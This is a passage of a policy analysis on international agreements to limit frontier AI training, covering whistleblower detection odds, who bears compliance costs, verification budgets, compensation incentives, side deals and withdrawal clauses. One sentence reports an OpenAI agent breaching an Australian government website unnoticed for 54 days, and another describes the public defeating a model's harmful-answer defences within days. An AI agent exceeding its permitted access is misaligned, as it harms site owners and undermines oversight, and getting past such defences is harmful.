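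Insiders have exposed violations that formal checks missed. Defectors revealed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, and an exiled opposition group revealed Iran's hidden nuclear work in 2002, according to Wasil and colleagues. A forbidden training run would be hard to hide from the people working on it. If *n* people know about it and each independently reports it with probability *r*, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. Suppose inspectors alone would catch 40% of breaches and the developer can pay at most $3 billion, so detection has to reach 67%. If 50 people know about the run, each needs only about a 1.2% chance of reporting it.

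Colleagues don't decide independently whether to report a violation. They often have the same loyalties, hold stock options in the same company and fear the same employer, so the chance that any of them reports could be much lower than if they decided independently. Legal protection and rewards can help, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases. But legal protection does little for an engineer whose own government treats a report to foreigners as espionage, which is a serious risk in China, and also in the United States if the project is classified.

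A government that can revoke a developer's licence can impose a penalty larger than the developer's cash. If a company can pay $3 billion in cash and would lose another $2 billion in future profits without its licence, the total penalty reaches the $5 billion needed when the chance of detection is 40%. Australia is moving in this direction, though not specifically to limit training. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for a dedicated regulator, independent checks on models, rapid notification of incidents and significant penalties. Australia is also considering an offence of failing to prevent such breaches, which would make it harder for developers to defend themselves by saying they didn't know.

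A licence deters a developer only if the developer believes officials would withdraw it. Officials may hesitate if the armed forces depend on the developer's models, and they won't withdraw the licence at all if the government itself ordered the forbidden training run. In that case the national regulator is helping to conceal the run, and other countries have to rely on foreign inspectors, their own intelligence services and any insider willing to risk reporting it.

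## Who pays the costs of compliance

A training agreement imposes costs even on developers who comply with it. They give up training runs, move chips, admit inspectors and tighten security. The company that first pays a cost can often pass some of it on, so dividing the costs fairly requires working out who ultimately bears each one.

Suppose the rules add 3 to the cost of a unit of AI service, such as a million words of output. In a competitive market, customers bear a share of roughly

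*a* / (*a* + *b*),

where *a* is the percentage by which sellers cut supply when the price they keep falls by 1%, and *b* is the percentage by which customers cut purchases when the price they pay rises by 1%. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 1, customers pay 2 more and developers absorb 1. If only one developer has to follow the rules, its customers can switch to a rival, and *b* might be 8 for that developer. Its customers then pay 0.6 more and it absorbs 2.4. These values are invented, and the formula is only a rough guide to a market with so few leading sellers.

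No published estimate of these costs under a training agreement appears to exist, so the table gives only the likely direction.

| Cost | Who pays first | Who probably bears it in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Forgone training and revenue | The developer | Shareholders, chipmakers, and customers who wait longer for better models |
| Idle or relocated chips | The owner of the chips | Shareholders, or the taxpayers and donors behind a university |
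| Security against theft | The developer | Customers, if every developer must meet the same standard, and otherwise shareholders |
| Inspection | The inspectorate and the site it visits | Taxpayers in member states, and some customers |
| Disclosure of secrets | The developer whose secret leaks | Shareholders, although rivals gain part of what they lose |
| A security assurance | The government that gives it | Its taxpayers, unless the recipient contributes |

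### Lost sales and idle chips

Governments already impose some of these costs without a training agreement. In 2026, Anthropic took its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline for several weeks to comply with American export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because of officials' concerns, according to Fortune (2026). The two companies presumably lost sales, and their customers had to use older models.

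A limit on training could cost each developer much less if it binds all of them, because much of their training spending goes towards taking customers from one another. Suppose two developers share a market worth 20 equally and each spends 6 on chips for training. If both stop training, each still earns 10 and saves 6, but a developer that stops alone may lose most of its customers. American cigarette companies seem to have benefited from a shared limit after Congress banned their television advertising from 1971, since they spent less on advertising and their profits rose. In the example above, the developers gain, but the chipmaker loses 12 in sales, customers never get the better models, and some researchers lose their jobs. MIRI proposes funding posts in safer research for these workers, which would shift part of their loss to taxpayers and make it more expensive for states outside the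 agreement to hire them.

An H100 that costs $31,000 and lasts five years loses about $6,200 of value a year, whether or not anyone uses it. Leaving 100,000 idle would therefore waste about $620 million a year, not counting buildings and electricity contracts. Owners would rather use them for something else. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals from the research group AI Futures Project, suggests that developers could use the freed chips to serve customers with existing models or to do safety research. In one version, they would have to use at least 70% of their computing power for outside customers and 25% for published safety research. Under a full pause, all of it would go to customers, and any they didn't want would sit idle.

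This would make a training limit less wasteful, but it would also change who loses. More chips serving customers would push prices down, so customers would gain some of what the chips' owners lost. A developer that had to publish its safety research would pay for all of it, while its competitors could also use the results.

Relocation is likely to be hardest on small owners. A large data centre could become a monitored facility without moving anything, but a university with 64 H100s would have to move its chips.

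### Security, secrets and promises

Only the extra security that an agreement requires is a compliance cost. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers into safety, security and compliance work during its training delay, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). But protecting models from theft also protects a company's income, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of this work the company would have done anyway. A company seeking compensation would have a reason to understate that amount.

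The cost of disclosure differs from other compliance costs because a rival can gain some of what the developer loses. If a developer loses 5 units of value because a rival learns its training method, and the rival gains 4, the two companies together lose only 1. A government will not count the rival's gain as an offset if the rival is foreign, and a leak that helps someone build a forbidden model could harm everyone. Lawfare describes cryptographic methods that would let one country run an agreed program on its private data and prove the result to another without revealing the data. Such methods could replace some of the losses from disclosure with spending on equipment and engineering.

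A security assurance may cost nothing for years and then a great deal. If the leading state promises help worth 20 units after a cyberattack, and the chance of an attack is 5% a year, the promise costs it an average of 1 unit a year. Government budgets rarely show this cost before an attack happens. Military forces that back a security guarantee cost money every year, and the recipient may share the expense. South Korea agreed to pay about 1.5 trillion won (roughly $1.1 billion) towards American forces on its territory in 2026.

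### What a six-week delay can show

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day it announced that it would postpone a training run by at least six weeks, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), from a German investor site, reports that this added about $190 billion to the company's value, bringing it to nearly $1.42 trillion. The rise could look like evidence that limits on training cost little.

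The delay is unlikely to explain much of the rise. The same site mentions speculation about strong November revenue, reports of a coming announcement on encryption, and the stock's entry into MSCI's global indexes at the end of that day. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that the index change forced some funds to buy, and that the company had already told investors in its October filing of a delay of more than a month. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), Anthropic warned in the prospectus that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue.

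A rough calculation shows that the cost would have been too small to detect in the share price anyway. Anthropic reported unaudited revenue of $33.2 billion and an operating loss of $1.3 billion for the first nine months of 2026, so its operating costs were about $34.5 billion, or $5.3 billion for an average six weeks. Stopping all work for six weeks would have wasted roughly that much, and the actual waste was smaller because staff and chips had other things to do. A loss of $5 billion would be about 0.35% of the company's value, or 37 cents a share, on a day when the price rose by $14.57.

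The revenue the company may have given up is harder to estimate. In the third quarter, Anthropic earned about $1.3 billion a week. If the next model would have raised this by 20% (an invented figure), a six-week delay would lose the company about $1.6 billion. The loss could be higher if customers move to a rival and stay there, or lower if smaller-scale research recovers some of the time. IANS reported in *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* that Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models. Postponing a release loses revenue sooner than postponing a training run, because those models already exist and could have been earning money.

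A delay differs from a limit that lasts for decades, because Anthropic expects to train the model eventually. Still, the episode suggests that a developer can postpone a large run and attract investors even with $900.9 billion in infrastructure commitments. EconoTimes takes that figure from the prospectus. A lasting training limit would put a good part of those commitments in doubt.

### What verification might cost

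The technical literature describes the equipment inspectors would need in much more detail than its price. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect some agreements to require "major investments", including special hardware in data centres and a shared data centre that both sides can check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) compares simple physical inspections with devices that would monitor chips automatically. The blog post *If you can't trust then verify* explains a draft design by Naci Cankaya that would let a foreign inspector check a data centre's work without taking its secrets away.

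| Source | Published figure | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Less than two years to design and test one kind of secure monitoring device | Engineers can add the device to existing chips |
| Harack and colleagues | Within a few years, inspectors could verify rules for data centres | States make a serious effort, even though developers may spread training over many small sites |
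| *If you can't trust then verify* | 300 clean checks a day keep cheating below 1% of the work | Inspectors choose the checks at random and can recognise a forbidden job |

There seems to be no budget for verifying a training agreement, but nuclear inspections give a rough sense of scale. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre. In the early 2020s, its regular budget for this work was about €150 million a year, or about €50,000 per activity and €115,000 per facility.

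AI inspectors might cost much more, because many would have to stay on site and could earn far more by joining a developer. Suppose 500 data centres each need five inspectors at $500,000 a year, including their equipment and travel. That would total $1.25 billion a year, or slightly less than one week of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. These inputs are guesses, but they suggest inspection would cost much less than the training it prevents. The cost could still be a heavy burden for a small country. MIRI expects small countries to hesitate for this reason and suggests that richer members share the cost, with the founding members doing most of the monitoring in the early years.

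Random checks could keep the cost of compliance down, because the number needed doesn't depend on the size of the data centre. If a share *q* of a data centre's work breaks the rules, the chance that *n* random checks all come back clean is (1 − *q*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*, so 300 clean checks give 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the work breaks the rules.

A training agreement limits the absolute number of operations, though, and 1% of a huge data centre's capacity can perform a lot of them. Suppose inspectors make 300 checks a day and a developer hides a run of 10^24 operations. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, the run would use about 12% of one day's capacity. On average, about 35 checks would land on it, however many days the developer spread it over. In a data centre a hundred times larger, the average falls to 0.35, and the chance of catching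 the run is about 29%. Inspectors would therefore need more checks in bigger data centres. Cankaya also designed the system mainly for running existing models, and according to the blog post, checking training would be harder.

Verification could burden customers of AI services in ways that an inspectorate's budget would not show. Scher and Thiergart consider limiting the connections between groups of chips, so that 128 chips could communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. The slow connection would be enough to send out text but not to train a large model across many groups. This would probably need only modest changes to existing equipment, but customers might get worse service from applications that send out much more data, such as video generation.

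States can also spend more money to make verification less intrusive, or accept more intrusion to save money. MIRI describes inspections that governments could arrange almost immediately, in which inspectors count chips, look for tampering, audit security and install cameras. Monitoring devices need years of research but might reveal less than inspectors would. A state worried mainly about secrets would want to pay for the devices, while one worried about an imminent catastrophe would want to send inspectors now.

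### Five ways to share a bill

Older agreements have divided such costs in quite different ways.

| Precedent | Who pays | Rough amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| START nuclear treaties, from 1991 | Each side, mostly for its own cuts and inspectors | No joint budget. New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year | Both sides made the agreed cuts. Inspections stopped in 2020, and the last treaty expired in 2026 |
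| Chemical Weapons Convention, in force from 1997 | The state that has the weapons pays for destroying them and for verification | About $40 billion for the United States | The last declared stockpile was gone in 2023, 11 years after the extended deadline |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, fund from 1991 | Mainly industrialised countries, through a common fund | $965 million for 2024–2026 | Countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances under the treaty's control |
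| Nunn-Lugar programme, from 1991 | The United States, for disarmament in former Soviet states | Up to $400 million at first, and several billion over two decades | More than 7,500 warheads deactivated. Russia later ended most of the cooperation |
| North Korean reactor project, 1995–2006 | A consortium, with South Korea and Japan paying most of the reactor costs | About $1.5 billion of a planned $4.6 billion | North Korea froze its plutonium production until 2002, but nobody finished the reactors |

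The START rule that each side pays its own costs suits two powers that make similar cuts and don't want each other's money. It would probably suit the United States and China for the same reason. But the governments in START owned their missiles, so each absorbed its own loss. Private companies own most AI chips, so each government would still have to decide whether shareholders or taxpayers pay.

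Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the possessor also pays when the work costs more than expected. In 1985 the US Army thought it could destroy the American stockpile for about $1.7 billion, a small fraction of the final cost. A common fund would have spread the extra cost over countries that had never made the weapons. The rule works less well when the possessor can't or won't pay. Other countries gave Russia substantial help, and when Syria said in 2013 that it couldn't afford to destroy its weapons, they paid most of the bill. The convention allows for such cases by letting its executive council decide that someone else should pay for verification.

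The Montreal fund pays a developing country's "agreed incremental costs", the extra expense of obeying the treaty. If a factory would have spent $5 million on new equipment anyway and must spend $8 million to comply, the fund pays $3 million. Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on the committee that approves the payments, so neither group can easily set the amounts alone. Paying incremental costs would suit dependent states in a training agreement, but the rule would be harder to apply to a frontier developer, because nobody can observe how much the company would have earned from a model it never trained.

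The United States had its own security reasons to pay for the Nunn-Lugar programme, and much of the money went to American contractors. The leading state might similarly pay to move chips in a dependent state into monitored facilities. But it is hard to imagine Congress paying to dismantle Chinese data centres, or Beijing accepting the money.

The Korean project shows the danger of putting most of a payment into one large asset. North Korea was supposed to repay the cost of the two reactors over 20 years, without interest, once they were working. When the agreement collapsed, North Korea had no reactor and the donors had a half-built site they couldn't use. A data centre promised in return for restraint could end the same way, although its owner could move the chips.

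### A ledger with a hidden payment

Suppose a training agreement costs a state's developer $10 million, inspection costs it another $1 million, and a common fund repays the full $11 million. If the leading state contributes 60% of the fund, the other members 30% and the state that hosts the developer 10%, they pay $6.6 million, $3.3 million and $1.1 million respectively.

Suppose the leading state also pays the host 6 in an undisclosed side agreement, nominally to help with the same costs. The parties have then paid a total of 17 against a cost of 11. The host contributed 1.1 and received 6, so it has gained 4.9 even though the fund had already covered those costs.

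If the host had to disclose the payment, the fund could deduct the 6 from the bill and would need only another 5, so the three contributions would fall to 3, 1.5 and 0.5. Compared with the secret arrangement, the leading state would save 3.6, the other members would save 1.8, and the host would be 5.4 worse off.

The fund could instead count the 6 as part of the leading state's contribution. The leading state would then owe only another 0.6, and the other members would save nothing.

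| Net payment by | No side agreement | Secret payment of 6 | Fund deducts the 6 from the whole bill | Fund credits the 6 to the leading state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading state | 6.6 | 12.6 | 9.0 | 6.6 |
| Other members | 3.3 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| Host | 1.1 | −4.9 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Total | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

Deducting the payment from the whole bill seems fairer to the other members, but crediting the leading state gives it a stronger reason to disclose. Under the Montreal Protocol, a donor can credit bilateral aid against up to 20% of the contribution it owes, if the aid relates strictly to compliance and covers agreed incremental costs. With the same cap, the leading state in the example could credit only 1.32 of its 6.

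The deduction is justified only if the 6 pays for costs that the fund also covers. The payment might instead be rent for a military base, or the price of persuading the host to join, in which case deducting it could make the host refuse to join. The host has an obvious reason to call any payment rent. The leading state might accept this if it needs the host's help elsewhere, even though an honest description would save it money. The fund's managers would therefore need to see the agreement and compare the rent with what similar bases cost.

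### Companies outside the agreement

A fund can reimburse companies for known compliance costs, but it can't easily compensate them for customers lost to competitors that don't have those costs. MIRI accepts that companies outside a training agreement could undercut those inside, and that the companies inside would then lobby their governments not to join. It proposes that member states ban imports of AI services from non-member states and deny those states chips.

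Suppose a unit of AI service costs 10 to produce, and complying with the agreement adds 2. A company outside the agreement with the same chips can charge 10, while its competitor inside must charge 12. If chip controls leave the outside company with older chips that raise its cost by 50%, to 15, it loses this advantage. Chip controls can therefore offset the cost of compliance, at least on price.

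Quality is a bigger problem than price, because a training limit holds back the models inside the agreement and an outside company may eventually offer a better one. An import ban would protect developers in their home markets but stop other industries there from buying the better service. A bank or carmaker inside the agreement would then have to compete with foreign companies that could use it. The ban would move the disadvantage from developers to their customers, who might lobby just as hard.

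A ban on outside AI services in member countries wouldn't protect members' sales in the rest of the world. It would leave 20% of the world market open to outside competition if members buy 80% of the world's AI services, and 70% if they buy 30%. A small early coalition would therefore get the least protection, just when it needed to attract more members. Customers could also get around a ban by downloading an outside model or using it through another country.

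Chip controls become more effective as the outside state's chips wear out, but better training methods weaken them. Suppose, using invented rates, that 15% of the state's chips fail each year, it can't replace them, and training efficiency doubles every year. After five years, 44% of the chips would remain, but they would provide about 14 times as much effective compute as the full set did at the start. MIRI expects that outside progress in algorithms would take many years to cancel the coalition's advantage in chips. It would also forbid people in member states from helping with dangerous research abroad.

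Outside companies may also not keep improving as fast as before. AI Futures Project argues that even a slowdown in the United States alone would slow China, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. Companies that catch up by copying would have less to copy if the leaders stopped.

Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017) reviewed studies of whether strict environmental rules drive business abroad. They found some harm to trade and employment, especially in energy-intensive industries, but it was small compared with other influences. AI services, however, could move more easily than steel mills, because a company can sell them across a border without shipping anything.

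The European Union now charges importers for the carbon emitted in making some goods. Members could place a similar charge on outside AI services, which would be milder than an import ban. A charge of 2 would cancel the cost advantage in the first example and still let customers buy the services. A charge would not be appropriate for a model that broke the training limit, because the members want to stop anyone from building such a model.

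The danger of undercutting therefore depends mostly on who joins. It would be serious for a group of middle powers with no control over chips, and much smaller for a coalition that included the United States, China and the main chipmaking countries. But MIRI's remedies work well only once that coalition exists, so they can't do much to bring it together.

### When compensation encourages building

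Governments might also repay developers to overcome their opposition. A developer that expects this may build more before the agreement starts.

Suppose a data centre costs *k* to build. It will be worth *v* if governments don't agree to limit training and nothing if they do, in which case its owner receives compensation of *R*. If the chance of an agreement is *q*, the developer builds when

(1 − *q*) × *v* + *q* × *R* > *k*.

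Suppose a data centre costs 10 to build and would be worth 12 without an agreement, but there is a 50% chance that an agreement makes it useless. Without compensation it is worth 6 on average, so the developer doesn't build. If the government promises to repay the full cost in the event of an agreement, the average rises to 11 and the developer builds. The developer no longer considers the risk of an agreement because taxpayers now bear it. Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro (1984) described the same problem with compensating landowners when a government takes their land.

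Payments above cost are worse. Suppose the data centre would be worth only 8 without an agreement, too little for anyone to build it for ordinary business reasons. If compensation is 15, the data centre is worth 11.5 on average, and the developer builds it in order to be paid for closing it.

Something similar happened with HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that factories produce as waste when making a common refrigerant. The United Nations' carbon credit scheme let factories in developing countries sell credits for destroying the gas. Wara (2007) estimated that the credits would be worth about €4.7 billion, while destroying the gas would cost less than €100 million. Later studies found signs that some factories produced more of the gas when they could earn credits from it. The scheme did exclude new factories, which prevented companies from building them just for the credits.

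The Montreal fund also uses a cut-off date, and generally doesn't cover the cost of converting factories that companies built after July 1995. For a later group of chemicals, the date was September 2007, when governments agreed to phase them out faster. A training agreement could likewise compensate developers only for chips that were already running on a cut-off date. Governments could choose a date that had already passed when they announced it, because announcing a future date would start a rush to build.

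A cut-off date in the past can be unfair to a company that built because its government encouraged it. Germany extended the lives of its nuclear plants in late 2010, then reversed the decision within months, after the Fukushima accident. Its constitutional court later held that companies deserved compensation for investments they had made relying on the extension. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four utilities about €2.4 billion to settle this and other claims from the nuclear phase-out. Governments now urging developers to build data centres may face similar claims.

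If compensation covered cancelled contracts for data centres that don't exist yet, a developer could sign more of them before the agreement, perhaps with generous cancellation fees payable to a company it partly owned. To prevent this, the cut-off date would have to apply to contracts as well as chips.

A fixed payment that doesn't depend on capacity would remove the incentive to build more, though it would give some developers too much and others too little. Governments could also subtract from the compensation what a developer still earns from its chips and from older models that no longer face competition from new ones. If a chip cost $31,000 and is still worth $25,000 for running existing models, its owner has lost $6,000, so a fund that paid the full price and let the owner keep the chip would overpay by $25,000.

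## How a training agreement could handle side agreements

A common fund can't deduct undisclosed bilateral payments. Secret exemptions, promises of protection and deals to overlook a breach pose the same problem. A training agreement can deal with side agreements only if members must disclose them and someone has the power to act. The most detailed proposals focus on chips, training runs and inspections, but their rules would still affect side agreements, sometimes in ways that may be unintended.

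### What the proposals offer

The main alternative to the MIRI draft is the Secure Chips Agreement, which Belfield (2024) proposes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Its members would export large numbers of advanced chips only to states that follow the safeguards of a new international AI agency.

| Question | MIRI draft | Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who must join first? | The United States and China, which form an Executive Council | The United States and the allies that control the chip supply, probably without China |
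| What do joiners receive? | Permission to buy, make and use AI chips under monitoring | Permission to import advanced chips |
| Who pays? | Executive Council members, on a scale they set themselves | Belfield's outline has no funding rule |
| What happens to outsiders? | No chips by default, and possible sanctions, sabotage or military action | No advanced chips until they comply |
| Are bilateral deals allowed? | No general rule, but a technical body must approve transfers of chips | No rule in the outline |
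| How does a party leave? | It gives 12 months' notice and gives up its larger chip clusters | No exit clause in the outline |

The Secure Chips Agreement would forbid only the frontier training runs that its members considered too risky, which makes it easier for a leading state to accept. But it relies almost entirely on chips as the reward for joining, and the United States has since granted access to chips in separate deals. The UAE's government and its largest AI company already have a licence exemption, so they would gain little by accepting new safeguards to get chips. Bilateral deals made before a training agreement can therefore make staying out of it more attractive.

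Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, recommend a conditional treaty. Developers could train above a computing threshold if they passed audits of their models, information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause a project if its risks were unacceptable.

Under such a treaty, the most important side agreements might concern whose test results are accepted. Scholefield and colleagues explain that an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from its own country, because those tests require security clearances. Other institutes would then have to accept its results. Two governments could abuse this by each accepting the other's lenient tests. A common standard and occasional repeat tests by a third institute would make that harder, though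 the third institute would need clearance too.

A coalition of middle powers would need different answers. These are inferences, and most follow from how easily a larger state could buy off the members one at a time. The first members would have to include the Netherlands or another country on which chipmaking depends, because the United States and China, as outsiders, could otherwise ignore the coalition. With such a member, the coalition could offer them entry or withhold chipmaking equipment. The members would fund the coalition themselves. It would need strict rules on bilateral deals, since one secret American offer might cause it to start collapsing. A long notice period for withdrawal would give the remaining members time to make a counteroffer.

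The most drastic option is to stop making AI chips. Scher and colleagues consider this as a fallback if inspectors can't monitor production or prevent smuggling. Fewer chips would go missing, but the world would lose the safe uses of new chips, and inspectors would still have to check that factories weren't making them. If governments also destroyed the existing chips and dismantled the supply chain, a state that wanted to cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild.

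A production halt would also remove one of the most useful side payments, access to new chips. The leading state could still offer access to existing chips, but if 15% of them failed each year, as in the earlier example, fewer than a fifth would remain after ten years. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would lose much of a valuable industry and would probably ask for large payments.

### What the MIRI draft would do to private deals

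Suppose the leading state promises the dependent state 10,000 chips for joining. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the two governments would have to notify the technical body at least 14 days before moving the chips. The transfer would also need the body's approval, which would be the default for sales between members. The treaty would expose side agreements that offer chips, but not those that offer money, military help or a promise to ignore a breach.

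The leading state couldn't guarantee permission to train, because any run between the monitoring threshold and the ban needs written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. If the United States promised to let an ally train a large medical model, China could refuse or ask for something in return. Requiring both approvals protects against favouritism but lets either government demand concessions for its approval.

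Exemptions work similarly. The technical body may allow training runs that the ban would otherwise prohibit, for purposes such as medicine, self-driving vehicles and safety tests, and either Council member may veto them. The United States therefore couldn't exempt an ally if China objected. But the two could tolerate each other's exemptions, and could even amend the agreement without a vote by the other members, so the third state in the earlier example might lose 8 and have no say. Scher and colleagues keep the Council small so that it can act quickly, and they expect other powerful states to bargain for seats.

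The Council must also agree unanimously to a challenge inspection. A Council member that had promised to protect a friendly state could keep its promise by withholding consent. It could apparently also block a finding against itself, since the draft doesn't exclude an accused member from the decision.

Security guarantees would clash with article XII of the draft, which lets members take "Protective Actions" as a last resort against a project aimed at superintelligence. These range from cyber operations to military strikes, and other members agree not to retaliate. If the United States had promised to defend the dependent state, and China disabled one of that state's data centres because it suspected a forbidden training run, the United States would have to break either its guarantee or the treaty.

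Negotiators could avoid this by stating that the guarantee does not cover proportionate action against a confirmed breach. The dependent state would insist on confirmation, because a rival could use a false accusation as a pretext for acting. But the draft allows a member to act on credible evidence, and waiting for inspectors might give a real violator time to finish.

Scher and colleagues include one negative security assurance in a hypothetical series of steps towards the treaty. The United States and China would jointly declare that neither would be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, including power grids, health networks and election systems. The declaration would carry no penalty unless the two countries added one. It would also be easy to evade, because a government could claim that the other side had struck first, and proving who carried out a cyberattack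 is often hard.

### Local inspection agreements under a common rule

The MIRI draft leaves many technical details to annexes. Scher and colleagues compare this approach with that of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections, but each settles the details in a separate agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Belfield notes that the model text for these agreements dates from the early 1970s, more than a decade after the agency was founded.

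Each of these agreements is bilateral, but the agency is a party to all of them. It can start from the same text every time, compare the results and refuse a concession that it wouldn't give to others. Two governments that negotiate privately have no common partner to do this. A training agreement could therefore require members to make inspection arrangements with the treaty body rather than with each other.

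Terms can still be weak when every state signs its agreement with the same body. From the 1970s, states with little or no nuclear material could sign a short protocol with the IAEA that suspended most of the usual inspection rules. In 2005 the IAEA's board concluded that this was a weakness and tightened the standard protocol. The agency then had to persuade each state to accept the change, and some held out for years. A training agreement could avoid this delay by requiring every local agreement to adopt later changes to the standard text automatically, although some states would refuse to make such an open-ended promise.

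It would also help if the treaty fixed the result of inspections and local agreements fixed only the method. Suppose every data centre must have at least a 90% chance of being caught if it hosts a forbidden run. A commercial site might achieve this with resident inspectors. A military site that won't admit them might use power sensors that would detect 60% of forbidden runs and two kinds of automatic check that would each detect 50%. If these methods fail independently, they miss

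0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10%

of forbidden runs, so the site meets the standard. If its government persuaded the treaty body to drop one automatic check, the miss rate would double to 20% and the site would fail.

The percentages are invented, and nobody can yet measure such rates well. Still, such a standard would let other members object to a weak local agreement without insisting on identical inspections everywhere. Scher and colleagues want less physical access to sensitive sites and more automatic monitoring of them, and admit that states might see this as unfair. The treaty should also state that it prevails over any conflicting local agreement.

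A separate instrument can bring in a participant that can't easily sign the main treaty. Taiwan isn't a party to the NPT, but it accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the agency and the United States. China would be very unlikely to agree to Taiwan joining an AI agreement as a state, and Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement like the NPT one.

### Raising the limit

Most proposals assume that the limit will eventually end or loosen. Finke examined eight older treaty regimes, including the NPT, START and the Paris Agreement, and found that none set specific conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mainly deal with states that want to leave early.

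Finke compares possible relaxation conditions by four criteria. *Accuracy* is whether the condition tracks the real danger, even when companies or governments try to manipulate it. *Verifiability* is whether everyone can tell when the condition has been met. The other two are how much sovereignty states keep and whether older treaties offer a good precedent. Finke considers accuracy the most important and precedent the least.

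| Condition for raising the limit or leaving | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty kept | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
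| Conditions that members specify later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

These are one author's judgments, and the high mark for verifying an absence of incidents looks too generous. An absence of reported incidents may only mean that nobody is looking for them. OpenAI didn't notice its own agent's breach of an Australian government website for 54 days.

Progress in safety rates highest for accuracy, but it is hard to turn into a test. Finke describes an AI system with defences against users who try to extract harmful answers. Testers spent about 3,000 hours on it, and none extracted answers to all ten test questions. Several people did so within five days of the developer opening the challenge to the public. If the first result had been the condition for raising a training limit, the limit would have risen too early.

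Because nobody yet knows what the right test is, Finke recommends a first phase of five years with the limit already in force. During that phase, a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members couldn't agree on them, they could extend the first phase by two years or end the agreement. This gives researchers time, but a state that wanted to resume training could reject every proposal and wait for the agreement to expire.

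### Leaving with four months' notice, or twelve

Finke would also let a member withdraw after an extraordinary event, with four months' notice. Finke considers an outsider that was far behind but now has enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale frontier data centre takes 12 months, but one frontier facility was built in about four. A member that gave notice when construction began would be free to train by the time even a very fast project opened. With 12 months' notice, the outsider might have an eight-month head start.

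Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile in a set of 86 international agreements. A period this short would be unnecessary if members could reliably stop outsiders from obtaining chips or see outsiders' plans well in advance. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

The calculation assumes a limit high enough that a run would need a large modern data centre, but the MIRI ceiling is much lower. Scher and colleagues calculate that 1,000 H100s could reach it in under 12 days, and an outsider could install that many without building a data centre on the scale Finke has in mind. Under that ceiling, four months' notice might be too long to keep members ahead.

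Scher and colleagues would instead require a departing state to spend its 12-month notice period helping the other members make sure that it can't build dangerous AI afterwards. It would have to hand over or disable its larger chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and other members could still take Protective Actions against it after it left. Scher and colleagues would deal with a dangerous outsider through pressure and, if necessary, force, whereas Finke would let members start training again.

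A dependent state might have to obey the rule on surrendering chips, especially if its chips are abroad, but the United States or China could refuse. North Korea left the NPT and accepted the sanctions that followed. Scher and colleagues mention stronger arrangements that negotiators could add, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips. These would make withdrawal much less attractive, but each government would have to trust its rival not to use the switch first.

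### When the limit changes and the promise remains

A ten-year security assurance would outlast Finke's five-year first phase, so negotiators would have to decide what happens to it when the limit rises or a party leaves the agreement. The answers here are inferences from how assurances and side payments work.

If the training limit rose from 10^24 to 10^25 operations, the leading state could probably make better use of the change than the dependent state. The dependent state would then have more to fear, so a promise not to attack it should continue. A payment for its restraint could shrink, because complying would cost it less. If compliance cost it 10 units a year under the old limit and 4 under the new one, a payment of 4 a year would be enough.

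Side payments that stop when the limit rises would also distort the decision to raise it. The dependent state would have a reason to vote against a safe relaxation to keep receiving chips, and the leading state would have a reason to support a dangerous one to stop supplying them. Finke expects interested parties to put pressure on relaxation conditions. Side payments with end dates that don't depend on the limit would at least remove this motive.

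**The recipient withdraws.** New deliveries of chips and money should stop when the recipient gives notice, because they would help it train after it left. The leading state's promise not to attack should last through the notice period, as long as inspectors keep their access. If the promise lapsed on the day of the notice, the recipient would be safer leaving in secret. After the notice period, the ordinary ban on the use of force still applies, but a treaty like the MIRI draft would make an exception for action against dangerous training.

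The consequences of withdrawal should also depend on the reason for it. A state that withdraws because its protector secretly broke the training limit shouldn't lose its protection.

If the state that gave a security assurance breaks the training limit, its promise of restraint must stay in force, because the recipient needs that promise most when the giver is secretly becoming stronger. The giver is also least likely to keep its promise then, so a deposit of chips or money held abroad would be worth more to the recipient than the right to complain. The treaty could require the giver to forfeit the deposit as soon as inspectors confirmed the breach.

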